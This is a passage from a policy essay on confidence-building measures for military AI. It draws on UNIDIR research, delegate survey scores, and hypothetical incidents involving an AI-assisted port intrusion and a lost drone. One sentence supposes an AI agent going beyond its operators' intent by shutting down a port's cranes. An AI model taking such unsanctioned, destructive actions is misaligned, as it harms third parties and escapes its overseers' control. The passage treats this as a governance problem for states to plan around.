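| Cooperation | Strengthen domestic controls on proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Cooperation | Raise AI risks in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
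| Cooperation | Create a GGE on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Constraint | Agree limits on high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Constraint | Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Delegates found national strategies the most acceptable option, but expected more impact from several others. They gave limits on high-risk uses the highest score for impact and a middling one for acceptability. Puscas suggests that the prospect of a politically binding document may have deterred some states. Military dialogue scored well on both scales, perhaps because it requires no commitment beyond talking. If negotiators followed Dominioni's advice to start with what is feasible, and judged feasibility by acceptability alone, they would begin with national strategies and might delay the measures that delegates thought would help most.

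The expert group came last on both scales. Puscas suggests that support for new bodies was weak because some states may have feared duplicating other talks and small delegations have few people to send. Delegates also preferred expert exchanges on AI safety to a new international mechanism, although some respondents scored the mechanism highly. Puscas cautions against reading that preference as a rejection of work on AI safety. She also thinks some states may have been wary of a code of conduct for autonomous weapons because they want a binding treaty.

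Puscas does not give the number of respondents, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. If 20 people voted and two of them had scored an option one point higher, its average would have risen by 0.1, as much as the difference between many of the options. UNIDIR also chose which states to invite, and delegates' scores do not commit their governments. Puscas presents the results as illustrative and accepts that a larger group might have given different scores.

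Small differences therefore cannot support much interpretation. For example, Puscas offers two explanations for why delegates preferred international work on proliferation to domestic controls, but the gap was only 0.2 for acceptability and 0.1 for impact. The reluctance to create new bodies is more credible, because the expert group scored well below most other options and participants warned in discussion against having too many forums.

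Delegates approved of nearly all the options, with 14 of the 16 averaging at least 3.0 for acceptability. Most of the options were broad and left the difficult details open, which makes these scores less encouraging. According to Puscas, participants called most of the measures desirable in theory and said their scores reflected what seemed feasible at the time. She recommends that future talks use tabletop exercises with concrete scenarios, which would show more clearly where governments disagree.

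## Whether the cyber measures suit military AI, and how the proposals were received

The contact directory at the centre of Dominioni's research is not on Puscas's list, but governments could adapt it for military AI. How well it would work depends on how closely a military AI incident resembles a cyberattack.

### The case for transfer

Neither author sets out a formal argument for moving the cyber measures to military AI. Reconstructed from their work, the argument would have four premises:

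1. The states involved want to avoid acting on a misread incident.
2. They can recognise an incident involving AI early enough to ask about it.
3. The contact who receives the question has the knowledge and authority to answer it.
4. The answer does not give away valuable secrets.

If all four hold, a network of contacts should make escalation less likely. Each of them is open to challenge.

Governments that find confusion useful could misuse a contact network. One might send a drone across a border to test a neighbour's radar, then use the network to blame the software. AI systems do malfunction, so the neighbour would struggle to disprove the excuse, though it would become less believable each time. The network is mainly for governments that fear an accidental war, and rivals can share that fear. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated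 Press story, mentions a September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. The proposal suggests some interest in a direct channel, but it doesn't show that either government would answer honestly.

It can also be hard to recognise that AI played a part in an incident. A radar operator can see that a drone is in the wrong place, but not whether a pilot or a program sent it there. The caller doesn't need to know this, though, and can just describe what happened and ask whether anyone ordered it. There may also be no time to call, since the air defence system in Puscas's example starts firing after eight seconds. A call that comes too late to prevent the first shot may still prevent retaliation. If both sides had automated their responses, a call would not help, and they would need to have agreed on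 limits beforehand.

The contact may not know why the system behaved as it did. Argüello (2026), in a policy brief for the NPSGlobal Foundation, argues that for most states the urgent challenge will be buying, licensing and operating advanced military AI, not developing it. The people best able to explain a failure may therefore work for a foreign supplier. But the urgent question is usually whether the state intended the action. An air force knows whether it ordered a flight, even if it needs weeks to find out why the drone left its route. It may be harder to give the contact enough authority than enough information, because few officers can speak for their government in the middle of the night.

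Secrecy is probably the most serious obstacle. Mark Tsagas, in Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, blames it for the lack of agreements on AI in weapons systems. An air force that admits its drones get lost without a satellite signal tells its rivals how to defeat them, and every drone with the same software may share the weakness. A contact could say much less, for example that nobody ordered the flight and that the neighbouring state may shoot the drone down. This would reveal almost nothing about the software, but it would also prove very little, so the neighbour would have to judge by what it can see, such as whether similar drones stop flying near the border.

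### An AI-assisted intrusion

The paper on AI and ICT security that Dominioni wrote with Giacomo Persi Paoli (Persi Paoli and Dominioni, 2024) is useful for testing these premises on a cyberattack. They divide an attack by where it takes place relative to the network perimeter, the systems that separate an organisation's own network from the wider internet. Outside the perimeter, attackers collect information from sources such as social media, job advertisements and criminal forums. On the perimeter, they face firewalls, email filters and log-in checks. Inside it, they can reach servers, staff computers and sensitive files.

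In 2024 the two authors judged that AI helped attackers most outside the target network's perimeter and least inside it. Attackers seldom had enough data from the network to train a model. They would also have had to smuggle in a whole AI model with their malicious code, and security software would probably have noticed it because of its size. Defenders were in the opposite position because their own networks gave them plenty of training data.

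The authors expected their account to need updating, and the part about attackers is now out of date. AI agents can find weaknesses and move through a network with little human direction, and the model can run on a distant server. In July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, states including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier that speeds up malicious operations and makes them easier for attackers with few resources.

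In a hypothetical attack on a port that handles military cargo, an AI system gathers the names and roles of the port's staff from public websites and writes each of them a convincing email. One employee types a password into a fake log-in page. An AI agent then uses the account to search the port's servers and begins copying shipping schedules.

While the attackers are still outside the perimeter, the port has no evidence to report. Once the emails reach its filters, it has some, including the senders' addresses and the server that hosts the fake page. Its government can pass these details to the contact in the country where the server is located and ask for help taking it offline. After the agent gets inside, the request becomes more urgent. The evidence also becomes more sensitive, because the port's logs may show what the attackers took, but the government can leave that information out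 of its message.

Existing cyber contacts could handle all of this, because technicians already exchange this kind of information and the request is much the same whether a person or a program wrote the emails. The main difference is volume. If AI allows less skilled attackers to run more campaigns, contacts will receive more requests. Some Pacific island states already worry about the burden on their small teams.

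The case would be harder if an AI agent went further than its operators intended, for instance by shutting down the port's cranes. The government behind it could truthfully deny ordering the damage but would still be responsible for the agent. A contact who said only that the damage was unintended would mislead the port's government.

### A drone that crosses a border

In the second hypothetical incident, an autonomous surveillance drone loses its satellite signal, mistakes one river for another and ends up 15 kilometres inside a neighbouring country. The neighbour's radar operators spot it within minutes but can't tell whether it is lost, photographing their air defences or guiding an attack.

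The neighbour would reach a diplomat or a computer emergency team through the cyber directory. Either would have to track down the air force unit that launched the drone, and by then the neighbour might have acted. An air force operations centre would be a much better contact. An officer there could confirm that nobody ordered the crossing, explain whether the drone carries weapons and estimate when it will run out of fuel. The officer could also promise that the air force will not retaliate if the neighbour shoots it down. The neighbour could check part of this account by watching for other aircraft.

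Some neighbouring armed forces already have direct lines for such emergencies, and a separate directory for AI might only confuse people about whom to call. How the cyber directory is maintained is more worth copying than the directory itself. Armed forces could list an office instead of a person, test the line regularly and rehearse a call in which the officer doesn't know what the drone will do next. The problems Dominioni found in other directories, such as outdated details and contacts without authority, could easily arise in a military one.

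Cyber contacts might still matter later in the drone case. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*, an article about a 2026 conference on cyber conflict, explains that cyber operations avoid some of the hardware problems, notably in sensing and movement, that armed forces face when they put AI into physical systems. It also warns that those systems will be targets for cyber operations. A faulty sensor, poor software or a hacker, possibly one working for a third country, may therefore have sent the drone off course. An officer who blames a malfunction in the first hour may have to retract that a week later. It would be safer to say at once whether the flight was deliberate and leave the cause to investigators, who might need help from cyber contacts abroad.

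### What UNIDIR would carry over from cyberspace

In the 2024 paper, Persi Paoli and Dominioni also briefly recommend exploring how existing CBMs, together with others that might be designed for AI, could support transparency and trust. This is one of four topics they propose for discussion, alongside international law, norms and capacity-building. The recommendation concerns AI in ICT security and falls well short of a framework for military AI. Still, a combination of old and new measures suits the two incidents, since states could use existing cyber contacts for the port but would need military ones for the drone.

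UNIDIR returned to the comparison in September 2026 with *From Cyberspace to AI*, whose authorship is unconfirmed. The institute's one-sentence summary mentions convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence building, but not which CBMs could be carried over. Some norms may be easier to apply to military AI than a contact list. For example, the norm against damaging another state's critical infrastructure is about the result, so governments could apply the same standard to a drone strike on a power station as to a computer virus. A contact list is useful only if it names the right people, and those would be different for military AI.

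It is also unclear which UN body should deal with the overlap. At the Global Mechanism's session in July 2026, some delegations asked it not to duplicate discussions of AI in other UN processes. Yet UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* finds that the governance of AI in ICT security does not fit clearly into the existing framework for cyberspace, and suggests that the Global Mechanism discuss the gap. A cyberattack on a drone's navigation software, for example, would concern both the cyber talks and those on military AI, and each forum might leave it to the other.

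### Responses to UNIDIR's proposals

Few published sources respond directly to Puscas's proposals. The main exception is the May 2024 workshop, where UNIDIR chose the participants and Puscas wrote up the results. Support for CBMs in general is much easier to find, but it doesn't show that governments have considered her list. The idea also predates her project, since a UNIDIR report from August 2020 had a section on CBMs for AI that supports military decisions.

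The *Blueprint for Action* from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM, 2024) encourages the development of "trust and confidence building measures", legal review procedures and exchanges of good practice. It also supports national strategies, rigorous testing and human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons.

All of these subjects appear in some form on Puscas's list. UNIDIR advised the governments that hosted the summits, so her work may have had some influence, but the Blueprint does not mention it and many of the ideas were already circulating. The Blueprint also does not specify which CBMs states should adopt or who should run them. It would fail the test that Puscas took from the UN's space experts, which requires a measure to specify who should do what, when and why.

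The General Assembly addressed military AI in December 2024 in resolution 79/239. According to UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the resolution recognised that military AI extends well beyond weapons. The Secretary-General then invited states, companies, researchers and others to submit views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. These areas include much of what Puscas's military dialogue is meant to address, such as software that helps commanders choose a course of action.

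In 2025, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations on military AI, in partnership with France, Kenya and Pakistan. UNIDIR facilitated them, and its researcher Yasmin Afina wrote the report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). Part of the report covers incident response, crisis management and risk reduction. CBMs are supposed to help with all three, so the report is evidence of demand for such measures. It is weaker evidence of demand for the measures on Puscas's list, because the consultations dealt with national policies and the REAIM process as a whole.

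Under a later General Assembly resolution, 80/58, states held their first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to Argüello, the resolution reaffirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of a military AI capability, from before its design to its sale and use. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the exchanges could lead to a more permanent forum, but they expect difficulties because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to develop norms together.

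RUSI's *UN Norms* counts 21 years from the start of the UN's cybersecurity negotiations to the end of the OEWG in July 2025. Governments discussing military AI can learn from that work, but they have only just begun their own talks.

Over 80 delegations attended the third REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. UNIDIR (2026) reports that its staff exchanged good practice on CBMs for military AI there with researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The conversation drew on the university's unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Puscas recommends this kind of "Track II" exchange, but the dialogue can't be a result of her project because it began earlier, in 2019.

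UNIDIR's newest initiative, the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, has broader political backing. The institute set it up in the summer of 2026 and describes it as a permanent platform. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in October that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all contributed funding, ABC News reported. He also announced a forum within the centre that would bring together people from "every relevant sector" to work on military AI.

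Joint funding by five rival nuclear powers is a stronger sign of interest than another general declaration. But Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, so the funding is not yet evidence of support for particular CBMs. He was more specific about companies, for which UNIDIR is developing voluntary guidelines. These could help with the drone incident if they persuaded suppliers to help investigate failures.

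### Models from outside cyberspace

Other researchers have drawn on different precedents. Miotto proposes building on the Vienna Document, the European agreement on military transparency. Romansky draws lessons from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

The Vienna Document suits the drone incident better than the cyber directory does. Under it, states name contacts for hazardous military incidents, and a state worried about unusual military activity can request an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. That is too slow for a drone in flight but could still prevent a crisis afterwards. But China is not a member, and the thresholds for announcing exercises are based on numbers of troops and equipment, so a major change in a weapon's software would not trigger them.

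The AI Act is more useful for deciding which systems a measure should cover. EU lawmakers largely sorted AI systems by how people use them and how much harm could result. Governments could do the same for military AI, for example by agreeing on a measure for nuclear early warning without first defining AI in general. This would partly answer the objection raised at UNIDIR's workshop that AI is not a single technology. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. It also relies on regulators who can demand documents and impose fines, and no regulator has those powers over rival armies.

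### CBMs and a treaty on autonomous weapons

The sharpest disagreement about CBMs concerns their effect on a possible treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement is reasonably concerned that voluntary measures could replace binding rules. Diplomats have limited time, and a government that opposes a treaty could present a list of CBMs as sufficient progress. In a war, when voluntary promises would matter most, it could also abandon them with few legal consequences.

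Supporters of CBMs reply that a treaty may take years and accidents could happen in the meantime. The United Kingdom adds that states would need CBMs to implement a treaty anyway. European history offers some support for this view. States agreed on the Helsinki measures in 1975 and signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in November 1990, within days of adopting the first Vienna Document. The earlier CBMs did not prevent a treaty, though the end of the Cold War made one much easier to reach.

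Cyberspace is a less encouraging precedent. Two decades of UN talks have produced norms and confidence-building measures, but no dedicated treaty on how states may use ICT against one another. The voluntary measures may not have caused the delay, since the major powers disagreed from the start about whether a treaty was needed.

Governments mandated the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. They asked the group to report to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, scheduled for November 2026. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

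The mandate makes it harder to argue that CBMs are keeping governments from working on rules at all. The fear of a weak substitute remains, because a non-binding text could resemble the code of conduct on Puscas's list. The dispute matters less for military AI outside weapons, such as software for intelligence or planning. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover most of those uses, so CBMs for them would not compete with it.
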